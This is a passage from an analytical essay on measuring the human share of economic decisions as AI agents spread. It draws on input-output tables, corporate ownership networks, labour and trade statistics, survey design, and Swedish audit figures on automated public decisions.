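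Value added is a doubtful guide to control over decisions. The supplier of the carriers' cheap scheduling system adds little value, but its choices affect every carrier. Temurshoev and Miller propose a fraction based on an industry's distance from its primary inputs, such as labour, and Chen, Xu and Gao, in *Reconciling Producer and Consumer Responsibilities*, propose a version that needs no chosen fraction. Neither would measure who has the power to change a decision. Sharing responsibility also does not change the human share of decisions, since AI still makes 90% of them whether the software firm or the household is held responsible. Sharing is best kept for reports by individual companies, where it prevents double counting.

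### Taking an industry away

Economists also study dependence by removing an industry from the table and recalculating, a method called hypothetical extraction. The analyst usually sets the industry's purchases, sales and final demand to zero, then compares the remaining industries' output before and after.

Removing software from the three-industry economy lowers logistics output from $54.1 million to $50 million, because carriers lose the software firms' business. Retail output doesn't change, because the calculation assumes that shops get their software elsewhere, perhaps from abroad. It therefore measures only the orders that suppliers would lose. With Ghosh's fixed sales shares, which follow the loss forward to customers, removing software cuts logistics output by 20% and retail output by 26%. Neither calculation gives a realistic forecast for a supermarket whose tills and ordering system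 have stopped working. Such a supermarket might sell almost nothing until it found a replacement.

Extraction is more informative about the human share. If the software industry were removed and nobody took over its decisions, retail's embodied human share would rise from 54.7% to 73.1%. Removing logistics instead would raise it to 60.0%. Software therefore lowers the share much more than logistics does, even though retail spends less on software.

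### Owners

Shareholders can sometimes replace the people who make a firm's decisions, or the AI systems that do. Tracing this power takes a calculation very similar to Leontief's. If an investor owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a carrier, the investor indirectly owns 36% of the carrier. Control can be greater than ownership, because a majority of votes is usually enough to win. Under a simple majority rule, this investor completely controls the holding company and, through it, the carrier.

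Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, applied this idea to the whole world. They put direct control in a matrix C, where each entry is the control one owner has over one firm, and the firms' values in a list v. The value that each owner controls, directly and through other firms, is then

c = (I − C)⁻¹Cv

This formula greatly exaggerates control when firms own each other. Suppose firms A and B are each worth $100 million. A owns all of B, B owns 99% of A, and an outside investor owns the other 1% of A. If control is proportional to ownership, the formula gives the investor control of $200 million, the full value of both firms. It gives A control of $19.9 billion because it counts the same value repeatedly around the ownership loop. Vitali and colleagues corrected for this by cutting the loops and treating outside owners separately. Here, this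 reduces the investor's control to $2 million and A's to $100 million.

Loops don't cause this problem in an input-output table, because each round is real production. But anyone who adapted the Leontief inverse to trace influence between firms, instead of output, would need a similar correction.

Vitali and colleagues started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and found a network of about 600,000 firms and shareholders. Just 737 owners held 80% of the control over the corporations' combined revenue. A core of 147 corporations, controlled almost entirely by its own members, held nearly 40%. About three-quarters of the core were financial firms. Three ways of estimating control from ownership showed similar concentration.

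A common objection is that owning shares isn't the same as controlling a company, particularly for fund managers who hold shares on behalf of savers and may rarely interfere. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical argument that financial institutions don't generally buy shares to exert control, but cite evidence to the contrary. They claim that the top owners are at least in a position to exert considerable control, through votes or informal talks. They also say that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. The data come from before the 2008 financial crisis, so they describe ownership today poorly.

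When applied to decisions, this kind of network can identify people who might step in if a carrier's AI agent made bad choices, but it shouldn't raise the routes' human score. An investor who could dismiss the carrier's directors has formal authority over every route but probably wouldn't notice any of them, so she would fail the revision test. If a fund lets an AI agent cast its votes, even formal authority passes through a system that possibly nobody is checking.

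### When an AI agent does the shopping

Final demand enters the Leontief model from outside, and the account includes no decisions by buyers. This omission is harmless as long as people do their own shopping, because we know that humans made the choices. If AI agents start to choose the shop, the brand and the quantity, the account will not show the change.

Suppose 5 cents are at stake in the household's own choices for each dollar it spends at the shop. The human share of all the decisions behind the purchase, including the household's, is then 64.3% if a person makes those choices and 43.1% if an agent makes them without instructions. The published figure would be 54.7% in both cases.

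The shift also affects the argument for gradual disempowerment, which relies partly on customers' ability to shop elsewhere. When a household's shopping agent chooses between two supermarkets, the supermarkets' pricing agents compete to be selected by that agent. The household's displeasure affects the supermarkets only if it changes the shopping agent's instructions. If the shopping agent's provider earns a commission from one of the supermarkets, the agent may also be following instructions from someone other than the household.

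The statistician can best include these choices by adding household shopping to the table as an industry of its own, which buys groceries and a shopping agent's services and delivers them to the family. The agent's decisions then stay with the groceries they concern. Assigning them to the software industry would average them across everyone who buys software, including bakeries. For example, a household might pay $10 a month for an agent that spends $600 on groceries. At 5 cents per dollar of groceries, the agent's decisions have a weight of $30, or $3 for each dollar of the subscription, compared with 20 cents for the software industry as a whole.

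A family's standing instructions are stored judgment too. Someone who tells the agent to buy from local dairies and keep the bill under $150 a week has partly decided every later order, provided she would notice if the agent stopped complying. With the family's general consent, a researcher could test this by having the agent switch to a distant dairy for a few weeks and seeing whether anyone notices.

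## Using labour statistics as a first estimate

Statistical offices record how many people work in each industry, their occupations and their pay, but not who makes decisions. A statistician could use those figures in place of decision weights in the supply-chain calculation to find how much human work it takes to supply a dollar's worth of groceries. Separating managers from other workers would then give a rough first estimate of where people make decisions. Economists have already built accounts like this to study trade.

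### Following managers through trade

Timmer, Miroudot and de Vries (2019), in *Functional specialisation in trade*, divide the work behind a country's exports into four functions: management, research and development (R&D), marketing, and fabrication (physically making things). As they explain in *What countries do when exporting* (2019), they collected employment and wage figures by occupation for 35 industries in 40 countries, and used each worker's occupation to identify the function. They then combined these figures with the World Input-Output Database (WIOD), whose tables link industries across countries, to find how much of the pay behind a country's exports goes to each function.

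One way to compare countries is to divide the share of labour income that a function, such as management, earns in one country's exports by its share in all countries' exports. If managers earn 15% of the labour income in a country's exports and 10% in all countries' exports, the country scores 1.5. A score above 1 means the country specialises in that function.

Between 1999 and 2011, advanced economies continued to specialise in R&D, management and marketing, while China specialised strongly in fabrication. Richer countries tend to specialise in R&D (the correlation with GDP per person is 0.63), but the correlation is much weaker for management (0.30). For example, the United States, Ireland and Spain specialise in management, while Japan and South Korea don't.

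Pay is a better proxy for judgment than hours worked, since firms tend to pay more to people whose decisions have more at stake. But the connection is loose. A chief executive who earns 40 times as much as a shop manager may make decisions with thousands of times as much money at stake, and a surgeon is paid for skill with a scalpel as well as for deciding whether to operate.

The OECD's *Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics* describes a database that counts jobs instead of pay. The database uses labour force surveys to break down employment in international supply chains by occupation, education, age and gender, for 43 countries from 2008 to 2018. It has only 12 industries, too few to separate software from many other activities. *The Occupation Content of Trade* (2024) provides newer data that classify the pay behind exports by both industry and occupation.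 A statistician could use these sources to make a baseline estimate of how much management lay behind a country's purchases before AI agents existed.

### Why management jobs grew or shrank

Los and colleagues used the same four functions to study changes in employment from 2000 to 2014. Their method was structural decomposition, in which they changed one part of the input-output calculation at a time and recorded the effect on the number of jobs.

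Suppose final buyers spend $100 million on electrical goods, every $1 million of which requires 10 managers somewhere in the world, and 60% of those managers work in France. France then has 600 managers in this supply chain. Some years later the goods need only 8 managers per $1 million, France has 50% of them, and buyers spend $130 million, so France has 520. Better technology removes 120 jobs, the move abroad removes another 80, and higher spending adds 120. (The figures are invented.)

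The total change is always 80 jobs lost, but the split depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst raises spending first, the increase adds 180 jobs and the other two changes together remove 260. Los and colleagues decomposed the change between each pair of neighbouring years and added up the results. They also converted workers into "efficiency units", equivalent to American workers, because an hour of work produces much more in some countries than in others.

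The table gives their results for management jobs in eight of the eleven countries they report, as percentages of each country's management jobs in 2000.

| Country | Technology | Trade | Consumption | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −6.6 | −13.5 | +37.7 | +17.6 |
| Germany | −29.2 | −25.1 | +33.9 | −20.4 |
| France | −25.5 | −17.1 | +39.2 | −3.4 |
| Italy | −18.1 | −39.4 | +59.3 | +1.8 |
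| Spain | −51.0 | −17.8 | +36.6 | −32.1 |
| Poland | −43.3 | +13.3 | +35.6 | +5.6 |
| China | −106.9 | +94.3 | +38.2 | +25.5 |
| India | +86.4 | +157.4 | +69.9 | +313.7 |

Technology reduced the demand for managers in every country except India. In China, it removed more than 100% of the original number of management jobs, which was possible because trade and spending kept creating new ones. "Technology" here covers anything that lets a supply chain run with fewer workers, including poorer countries catching up in productivity, so these figures don't measure the automation of managers' decisions.

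Even the totals are hard to interpret as changes in human judgment. Spain lost almost a third of its management jobs. Software may have taken over some of the decisions, but the remaining managers may also have made more decisions each, or surveys may have classified fewer people as managers. A change in classification is harder to rule out because the data use two versions of the international classification of occupations. The number of managers in India more than quadrupled, but people there probably did not make four times as many consequential decisions.

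The decomposition would be very useful in an account of decisions because it would separate the reasons for a change. A country's embodied human share could fall because firms handed decisions to AI, because production moved to countries where AI already made more of them, or because households bought different things. A government would probably respond differently to each.

### Hours, skill and interpretation

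Hickel and colleagues also divided the working hours in their account of world trade by skill level. The global North was a net recipient of labour at every skill level and in every sector, so the imbalance extends beyond low-skilled factory and farm work. Workers in the South contributed 90% of the labour in the world economy. According to the 2024 abstract, they received 21% of global income, and their wages were 87% to 95% lower than Northern wages for work of equal skill. The euro results were later corrected, which is a reason to treat those figures more cautiously than the hours.

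Hickel and colleagues call the imbalance "net appropriation", which implies more than the arithmetic shows. The input-output table shows where people worked and who bought the product, but not whether the price was fair. An economist could object that equally skilled workers produce more per hour in a well-equipped factory than in a poorly equipped one, so some of the wage gap would reflect productivity. Los and colleagues used efficiency units for this reason. Hickel and colleagues could answer that an hour of someone's life is the same length everywhere, and that poor equipment may itself result from unequal trade. The objection applies to the word "appropriation", not to the count of hours.

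Where human input seems to come from depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Counting hours puts nine-tenths of it in the global South. Timmer and colleagues measure pay by business function, and find that R&D, management and marketing are mainly in Europe, the United States and East Asia. Using hours as a proxy for judgment would therefore give the wrong location for most large corporate decisions.

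### How far human labour could fall

Edwards (2026) recalls in *Fortune* that Leontief asked in 1983 whether people could "go the way of horses", which lost their work to tractors. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, uses Leontief's own method to work out when demand for human labour would reach zero. This would happen only if nothing anyone bought required human labour at any point in its supply chain. A cup of coffee, for example, would have to be produced without a barista, roaster, trucker or farmer, and without anyone having built the truck.

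Albrecht gives an illustrative lower limit. Suppose AI takes over everything behind 85% of spending, and the other 15% goes to things like elder care, surgery, skilled trades and live performance, in which human labour makes up at least 30% of the cost. Labour's share of all spending is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

Haver Analytics puts labour's share of American income at 69% in 2000 and 61% in 2022. It finds no further drop due to AI up to early 2026. Albrecht stresses that a smaller share of a much larger economy could still mean more demand for workers.

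He also points out that American industries that buy a lot of software pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in industries that buy little. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that cloud services distort such shares, because national accounts treat a subscription as an intermediate purchase even when it serves the same purpose as equipment. Suppose a supermarket pays $60 million in wages, makes $20 million in profit and gets another $20 million of value from an AI system. If it owns the system, its value added is $100 million and labour's share is 60%. If it rents the same system for $20 million, its value added falls to $80 million and labour's share rises to 75%, though nobody's job has changed. An embodied account avoids this error because it also includes the value added of the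 company that rents out the system.

Albrecht calls 4.5% the lowest possible bound, but it holds only as long as the 15% and the 30% do. The economist Philip Trammell gives reasons to doubt the 15% in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the opposing case, that people will always want some things from other people, such as concerts, and that these will stay scarce as machine-made goods become plentiful. One of his formulas for a person's satisfaction is

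N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give with the products invented so far. Prices are proportional to how much satisfaction one more unit adds. If L is 1, N is 10 and K grows from 10 to 100, labour's share of spending rises from 9% to 99%. People already have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so another one is worth almost nothing to them.

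The result reverses if AI also invents new products. If N and K both rise from 10 to 100, labour's share falls from 9% to 1%. Trammell thinks this outcome is more likely, and compares human services to the original Coca-Cola. The drink kept its identity, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because companies kept inventing other drinks.

He gives three further reasons:

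- **Time.** An evening at a concert is an evening not spent on something else. If machines offer much better entertainment, people might skip the concert even if it were free.
- **Other scarce things.** Natural beaches, minerals and patented products are also in limited supply, and could take the spending that might have gone to people.
- **Status.** The rich may compete by owning companies instead of by employing other people. Those who prefer to invest would also end up with more of the wealth.

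Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that demand for human work will last. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors to people getting richer and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Richer households spend more on what Imas calls the relational sector, in which the person providing a service is part of its value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art, and says that these kinds of sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

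Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of AI-generated prints by only 21%, apparently because bidders assumed that AI could always make more. This supports his argument as it applies to art and luxury goods, but is less relevant to nursing, where exclusivity is rarely the reason patients want a human.

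A commenter on the essay, evidently Trammell, replies that Imas conflates two ways of getting richer. Rich and poor households today choose from the same products, whereas an economy that grows richer also invents new ones. The rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet human performers still receive almost none of total spending.

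Trammell and Imas both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share has fallen anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital. This supports Trammell on the direction of the share. Imas accepts that it may fall and claims only that it will stay well above zero. Their disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether machines can keep inventing things that people prefer to each other's company and care. Past spending can't settle that, because people have done the inventing until now.

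Even if labour's share of income stayed above zero, influence might not be widely spread. Trammell notes that the share could remain noticeable simply because a few top entertainers earned so much.

### The labour behind AI itself

Albrecht's lower limit assumes that the 85% of spending that goes to AI pays for no human labour. At present, AI services depend on the work of many people, including chip designers, factory technicians, electricians and the staff of AI companies. It is still unclear how much of each dollar spent on AI goes to these workers. The amount matters for economic growth because, if AI came to supply most of the economy's output with very little labour, the size of the workforce would limit growth much less.

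Different research groups could estimate this labour share for chip design, chip manufacturing, chip-making machines, data-centre construction, electricity and software applications, then combine their results using the Leontief inverse. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether AI was becoming less dependent on people, without anyone having to predict what future systems could do.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. The closest figure is in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), whose economic model uses a labour share of 66% for the AI sector, four percentage points below its figure for the whole economy. The 66% is based on a proxy, the information and communication technology industry, which includes a great deal of ordinary telecoms and software work. The figure also leaves out suppliers.

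For data centres, 66% is probably much too high. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, so running costs, including electricity and maintenance, are only 2% to 3% of the rent. Even if all of that money went to workers, most of the rent would still go to the owners or towards replacing the equipment.

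Other parts of the chain use more labour. Carpinelli and colleagues list recruiting and keeping top talent among the largest costs of AI companies, along with computing. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the workers who prepare training data and check AI outputs, many of them outsourced and hired for one-off tasks, and cites a business estimate that this market was worth $3.77 billion in 2024. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* models how many years of skilled trade work it will take to build AI infrastructure. These studies use different units and cover different places, so their figures can't be added up to give a labour share.

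Any estimate could also go out of date quickly. Bontadini and colleagues distinguish AI that replaces labour across the economy from AI that replaces labour in making AI, for example by writing the code for new models. In the second case, every product that uses AI would contain less human labour, even if the firm selling it had changed nothing.

### Work without judgment

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $40,000 a year for 2,000 hours of collecting items in an order chosen by software. An executive at the same company, who earns $1,500 an hour, spends 40 minutes deciding whether to close the warehouse, with $20 million at stake. The worker's year counts 3,000 times as much as the executive's decision if we measure by hours, and 40 times as much if we measure by pay. A measure based on decisions would give the worker's year no weight if the software leaves him no open choices.

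A labour account can miss a large loss of judgment. In the example economy of retail, logistics and software, suppose wages make up 40 cents of each dollar of output in retail, 60 cents in logistics and 50 cents in software. Labour then receives 72.9 cents of each dollar a household spends in a shop. Now suppose the carriers and software firms give all their remaining decisions to AI but keep every employee, at the same pay, to carry out its instructions. The embodied human share of decisions falls from 54.7% to 43.1%, while labour still receives 72.9 cents.

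Labour income might even hold up when there is hardly anything left that only people can do. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income depends partly on the product

(1 − β) × a^θ

where 1 − β is the fraction of tasks that still need a person, a measures how much AI helps people do those tasks, and θ is how strongly that help affects income. If the fraction falls from 10% to 1% while a^θ grows tenfold, the product stays the same. People would earn as much as before, other things being equal, from a tenth as many kinds of task.

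*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides each occupation into execution, which produces a first version of the output, and evaluation, which determines whether that version is correct, reliable and fit for use. In its model, AI takes over more of the execution as it improves, but people keep the evaluation because firms can't fully delegate certification, liability and the ownership of judgment. A statistician could bring a labour account closer to measuring judgment by tracing only the pay for evaluation through the supply chain. This assumes that people paid to evaluate actually evaluate, so the account would include all the evaluation pay of a loan officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the files.

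Surveys of job discretion give more direct evidence, because employees report whether they can choose the order of their tasks, their methods and their pace. In British surveys, discretion fell during the 1990s even though jobs came to require more skill. So people can lose control over their work while staying employed and becoming better trained, and this happened long before AI agents existed. A statistician could multiply each industry's hours by its average discretion score, which would give less weight to warehouse workers and others whose software assigns their next task.

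The adjustment would barely change the executive's figure, since 40 minutes of complete discretion is still only 40 minutes. The questions also cover only people's own tasks, which may involve no consequential decisions. A carer in a nursing home may be free to choose which resident to wash first but have no say in whom the home admits or what it charges. If an AI agent took over admissions and prices from the manager, the carers' answers might not change.

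## Collecting the missing data

Hours and pay don't show who decides, so a statistician would have to collect data on the decisions themselves. Of the four sets of figures the supply-chain calculation needs, statistical offices already publish one, industries' purchases, but firms hold most of the data needed to produce the other three.

| Ingredient | What exists | Age and detail | Who holds it |
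|---|---|---|---|
| Industry purchases | Input-output tables | Months to years old, for 50 to 402 industries | Statistical offices |
| Decision weights | Amounts on loans, orders and contracts, but not the difference between the options | Current, case by case | Firms |
| Decision intensities | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| Human scores | Records of approvals and overrides at some firms | Current, but patchy and in no common format | Firms and their software suppliers |

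*The Agentic Economy* found the same gap in worldwide data. Comparable figures on the tasks firms delegate to AI, their audit logs and human overrides don't yet exist.

### How old the tables are

Tables that cover the whole world have older figures and broader industries than tables for a single country. The next table compares the American tables from BEA, the FIGARO tables from Eurostat, and the OECD tables described in *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026).

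| Table | Coverage | Industries | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA, annual | United States | 71 | About 9 months |
| BEA, detailed | United States | 402 | Over 8 years |
| Eurostat FIGARO | EU countries and their main trading partners | 64 | Under 2½ years |
| OECD | 80 economies, plus an estimate for the rest of the world | 50 | Almost 3 years |

BEA publishes its annual tables each September, and the 2020 update added the tables for 2019 (BEA, 2020). The detailed tables lag far behind. When Arora (2026), BEA's director, explained in May how to trace the battery supply chain, the latest detailed table was still for 2017.

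The OECD launched its current edition in November 2025, with data up to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Part of the 2022 data is estimated from older tables, because Yamano and colleagues list no 2022 table for the United States or Germany, and the latest tables are from 2020 for China and 2019 for India. The OECD also groups supermarkets with wholesalers and car repairers in a single industry. Eurostat has begun to publish more detailed tables for Europe, covering 88 products and industries, according to EU Reporter.

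Imports are a weak point even in the American tables. No survey records which industries use imported goods and which use domestic ones, so BEA assumes that every industry imports the same share of a given product. In Arora's example, about 47% of storage batteries in the United States are imported, so the table shows imports as about 47% of the batteries each industry buys. The same assumption applied to software would hide the difference between a shop that uses a foreign AI agent and one that uses a local program.

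For a pilot in one country, the annual national table is the best choice. The international tables are needed only to trace imports.

### Where AI disappears

The American accounts do not list AI separately, so Highfill and Samuels estimated its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model suggested that AI raises productivity, but the results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

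A firm using AI might rent chips from a cloud company, pay a model developer for each request, subscribe to tools for managing models, or buy a finished application. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that these four markets took in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025. National accounts mostly record the payments as everyday purchases of services, mixed in with ordinary software and data storage. AI developers are now large enough to affect the average for the whole software industry. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI developers account for a noticeable fraction of the industry's output.

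Recording AI as a running expense distorts labour's share of income, but it mostly helps in tracing decisions. When a carrier pays for a planning system by the request, the system stays among the carrier's recorded inputs, whereas a system it buys outright counts as investment.

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) explains that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the new edition of the international rules for calculating GDP, will make AI a distinct type of software and count data as an asset. The new rules will also treat software licences of a year or more as the customer's assets, even if the software runs in the cloud. Long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware will count as the customer's investment too, if the customer bears the operating risk. Pay-per-request AI will still count as an everyday purchase.

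Counting AI investment more accurately could therefore distort the account of decisions. Suppose half of what shops pay for software in the three-industry example is reclassified as investment under the new rules. Retail's embodied human share would rise from 54.7% to 60.3%, even though the shops still use the same software. The statistician could avoid this rise by adding the use of these assets back in, as carbon accountants do with machinery.

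The new rules will also take time to reach the tables. The current edition of the OECD's tables mainly follows the 2008 rules, and so do the British accounts. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the draft section on AI did not mention AI services separately. After a respondent complained, the drafters proposed adding a few words to the paragraph on cloud computing.

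Even perfect categories would miss AI that nobody pays for separately. Coyle and Poquiz calculate that only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it in May 2025. Other AI comes as part of office software that firms already buy. They compare the problem to the arrival of steam power, when an input-output table would have shown rising sales of engines and cotton, but not that people had begun to work in factories.

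### What surveys ask

Just over 21% of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by TechInformed. If all firms made equally important decisions, and those without AI left every decision to people, the human share of decisions would be between about 79% and 100%. The true share could be lower, because large firms make more important decisions and some managers may not know that their software contains AI.

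The table lists the closest that four official sources come to asking about delegation.

| Source | Closest question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Has the business used AI recently? | What the AI was allowed to decide |
| Eurostat, survey of technology use in businesses | Does the business use AI to automate workflows or assist decisions? | Which of the two it does |
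| Census Bureau, Management and Organizational Practices Survey | Does the plant or its headquarters decide on hiring, pay, new products and prices? | Decisions that neither makes because software does |
| O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations | How freely and how often do workers make decisions, and how much do the results matter? | Decisions that no worker makes |

The management survey is the most useful model, because plants already use it to report who has the right to decide. In 2015 they also reported how much they could spend on equipment without permission from headquarters. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin cites evidence from the survey of a "J-curve" in manufacturing, in which productivity dips after a plant adopts AI and rises later. But the survey covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out shops, banks and carriers.

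O*NET covers the whole economy by occupation, and its ratings could help a statistician guess which jobs involve the most important decisions. But the ratings are a poor way to detect automation. If a bank moves its lending decisions from 50 loan officers to an AI agent and keeps five of the officers for difficult cases, those five may report more freedom and greater impact than before.

Researchers have also used O*NET's task descriptions to estimate what machines could do. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in 124 economies. It found that the share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The scores help predict which countries' firms report using AI, so a statistician could use them to decide where to look first. But a task counts as exposed if automating it is feasible and makes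 economic sense, whether or not any firm has done so.

Asking the current questions more often wouldn't fill the gap. EIG, an American think tank, recommends putting AI questions in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey every year and running more frequent AI supplements to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (EIG 2026). Brookings proposes combining surveys with usage data from AI providers, which would show how intensively each industry uses AI. A provider can count the requests from a supermarket's account, but it can't always tell whether one of the supermarket's buyers read the answers or an AI agent acted on them.

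### A minimal satellite account

A satellite account is the usual way to measure something the standard industry categories don't show. BEA has built them for areas including tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy, which it found made up 1.8% of American GDP in 2022. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps: find the relevant product categories, use outside data to isolate the relevant part of each, and use the tables to calculate the results by industry.

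Two official projects aim to measure AI's contribution to the economy. Arora (2026) promised in June that BEA would publish experimental statistics that year on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such as building data centres and developing algorithms. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised in September 2026, sets out a similar plan for Britain and identifies product categories related to AI. An account of decisions would also have to cover the firms that use AI, and would attach new data to each industry instead of picking out products.

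The following procedure is an illustration, and no statistical office appears to have tried it.

1. Choose three industries that buy from one another and differ in how much they automate, such as supermarkets, road freight and software.
2. Interview managers to list about ten types of decision that recur in each industry and have material effects. For supermarkets, these might include setting prices, choosing suppliers and dropping products. Leave out any type in which standing instructions settle every case.
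3. Draw a random sample of firms, then sample decisions from their logs. Give each decision a chance of selection in proportion to the money at stake, much as auditors do with invoices. Record rare, very large decisions in full, because a sample would probably miss them.
4. Calculate human scores from the logs. At a smaller group of firms, plant errors and test whether managers can still revise the instructions, then use the results to correct the other scores.
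5. Add up the decision weights, divide by the firms' output to get each industry's decision intensity, and attach the intensities and human shares to the input-output table.

The logs have to contain enough cases to estimate the score precisely. The loan officer who overruled 5% of recommendations had a human score of 0.29. The 95% range for that score would be roughly 0.06 to 0.45 if the statistician saw only 100 of her decisions, and 0.23 to 0.34 with 1,000.

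Tests at a few firms can correct scores based on logs from many. Suppose the logs from 60 firms give an average score of 0.40. Twelve of these firms also run the tests, and their average is 0.42 from the logs but 0.28 after testing. The tests lower their average by a third, so the statistician would also lower the average for all 60 firms by a third, to about 0.27. This works only if the twelve firms are typical, so she should choose them at random instead of asking for volunteers.

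Most industries would still have no data. She could guess their decision intensities from those of the industries she had measured, and report a range for the human share. If the three pilot industries account for 85% of the estimated decision weight behind groceries, and people make 55% of the decisions in those industries, the human share for the whole chain is between 47% and 62%. The lower figure assumes that AI makes all the unmeasured decisions, and the higher one assumes that people do.

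### Questions for firms

Many firms won't have usable logs, so the account would also need a questionnaire. It might ask about one type of decision at a time:

- In the past month, did software or an AI agent make any of these decisions without a person approving the individual case? Roughly what share, by value?
- Of the last 100 cases in which a person approved or rejected a proposal from software, how many ended differently from the proposal?
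- What is the largest amount the system can commit without a person's approval?
- Who can change the system's instructions, and when did someone last do so?
- Does another company run the system? If so, which one?

The question about spending limits adapts the one about equipment in the management survey. It would also supply part of what Kulveit and colleagues asked for, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. The last question would help the statistician assign decisions to the right industry. Managers may not know the answers, so she should compare a sample of their responses with the logs.

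Firms would have good reasons to refuse. A supermarket's pricing decisions are commercially sensitive, and loan or hiring files contain personal information. But for a yes-or-no decision, the formula for human scores uses only four numbers: how many positive and negative recommendations the staff accepted, and how many of each they overruled. The statistical office could send the firm a program that counts these cases on the firm's own computers, so the firm wouldn't have to share its files.

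Publishing the results is harder when a few companies dominate an industry. Statistical offices normally withhold a figure if readers could use it to work out one company's data. A separate entry for AI developers might have to be withheld for this reason, although it would be one of the most useful in the account. The office could ask the companies for permission to publish the figure, or publish a range instead.

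Small firms would object to the work involved. The office could send them a one-page questionnaire, leave each firm out for several years after it takes part, and collect data on standard systems from the software suppliers.

Liability is probably the hardest objection. Under California's rules on automated decisions, a bank that reports that its officers never change the outcome could be giving evidence to a regulator. American law already lets the Census Bureau use firms' answers only for statistics, and courts can't admit even a firm's own copy of its census return as evidence without its consent. The original logs have no such protection, and neither do any notes the firm keeps on the planted errors its staff missed. A pilot would need a legal guarantee that covers the test results as well.

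If the survey were voluntary, the firms with the least human involvement might be the most likely to decline. Suppose people make 70% of the decisions at half the firms in an industry and 30% at the other half. If only the first group responds, the account will show 70% when the true figure is 50%.

### How errors carry through

The three-industry example can show how much such mistakes matter. Suppose the true embodied human share of retail is 54.7%, but the statistician's estimate of each industry's direct human share is 10 percentage points too high or too low. A simulation can run through all eight combinations of errors. The table repeats the exercise with decision intensities at double or half their true values, and with shops' software spending recorded at double or half the true amount. The typical error is the root mean square, which gives more weight to large errors.

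| What is wrong | Lowest result | Highest result | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct human shares | 44.7% | 64.7% | 6.3 |
| Decision intensities | 34.1% | 70.3% | 11.8 |
| Shops' software purchases | 46.7% | 60.3% | 6.9 |

Errors in the human shares partly cancel if they are unrelated. With 64 equally important industries instead of three, the typical error in the final figure would fall from 6.3 points to 1.25. But if every share is 10 points too high, perhaps because firms with little human involvement declined to answer, the final figure is also 10 points too high, however many industries the account covers.

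By contrast, doubling every decision intensity doesn't change the human share, because the total weight and the human part both double. The statistician therefore only needs to know how much is at stake in each industry relative to the others, not the exact amounts.

The lack of this comparison is the most serious gap for a figure covering a single year. Nobody has measured the real stakes, and the amounts firms record can be far larger, so an error of a factor of two would be modest. For human shares, an error of ten points would be optimistic without any testing. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, choosing between counting reviews and counting comments could move the score by 47 points. Testing at a few dozen firms could considerably reduce the error in human shares. Measuring the stakes requires estimating what would have happened under each option, for many kinds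 of decision in every industry.

For measuring changes over time, consistent human scores matter more than correct intensities. Suppose carriers and software firms hand all their remaining decisions to AI, so that retail's true share falls by 11.6 points. With the same wrong intensities in both years, all eight combinations still show a fall, ranging from 4.5 to 24.9 points. But if the survey also overstated every industry's human share by 15 points only in the second year, the account could show a rise.

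## What existing records of automated decisions show

Some organisations already log each decision and mark the automated ones. Statisticians could use these records instead of a new survey, but only if they knew what "automated" meant in each. Swedish public agencies, online platforms in the European Union and AI developers each use the word differently.

### Benefit decisions in Sweden

*Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), an audit by Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), counts a decision as automated only if a machine makes it and no official takes part. The 13 agencies that answered the auditors' survey made 148 million decisions about people and businesses in 2019. Machines alone made 121 million of these, or 82%. Another 16 million went through the same automated processes but weren't fully automated, and the remaining 11 million went through no automated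 process.

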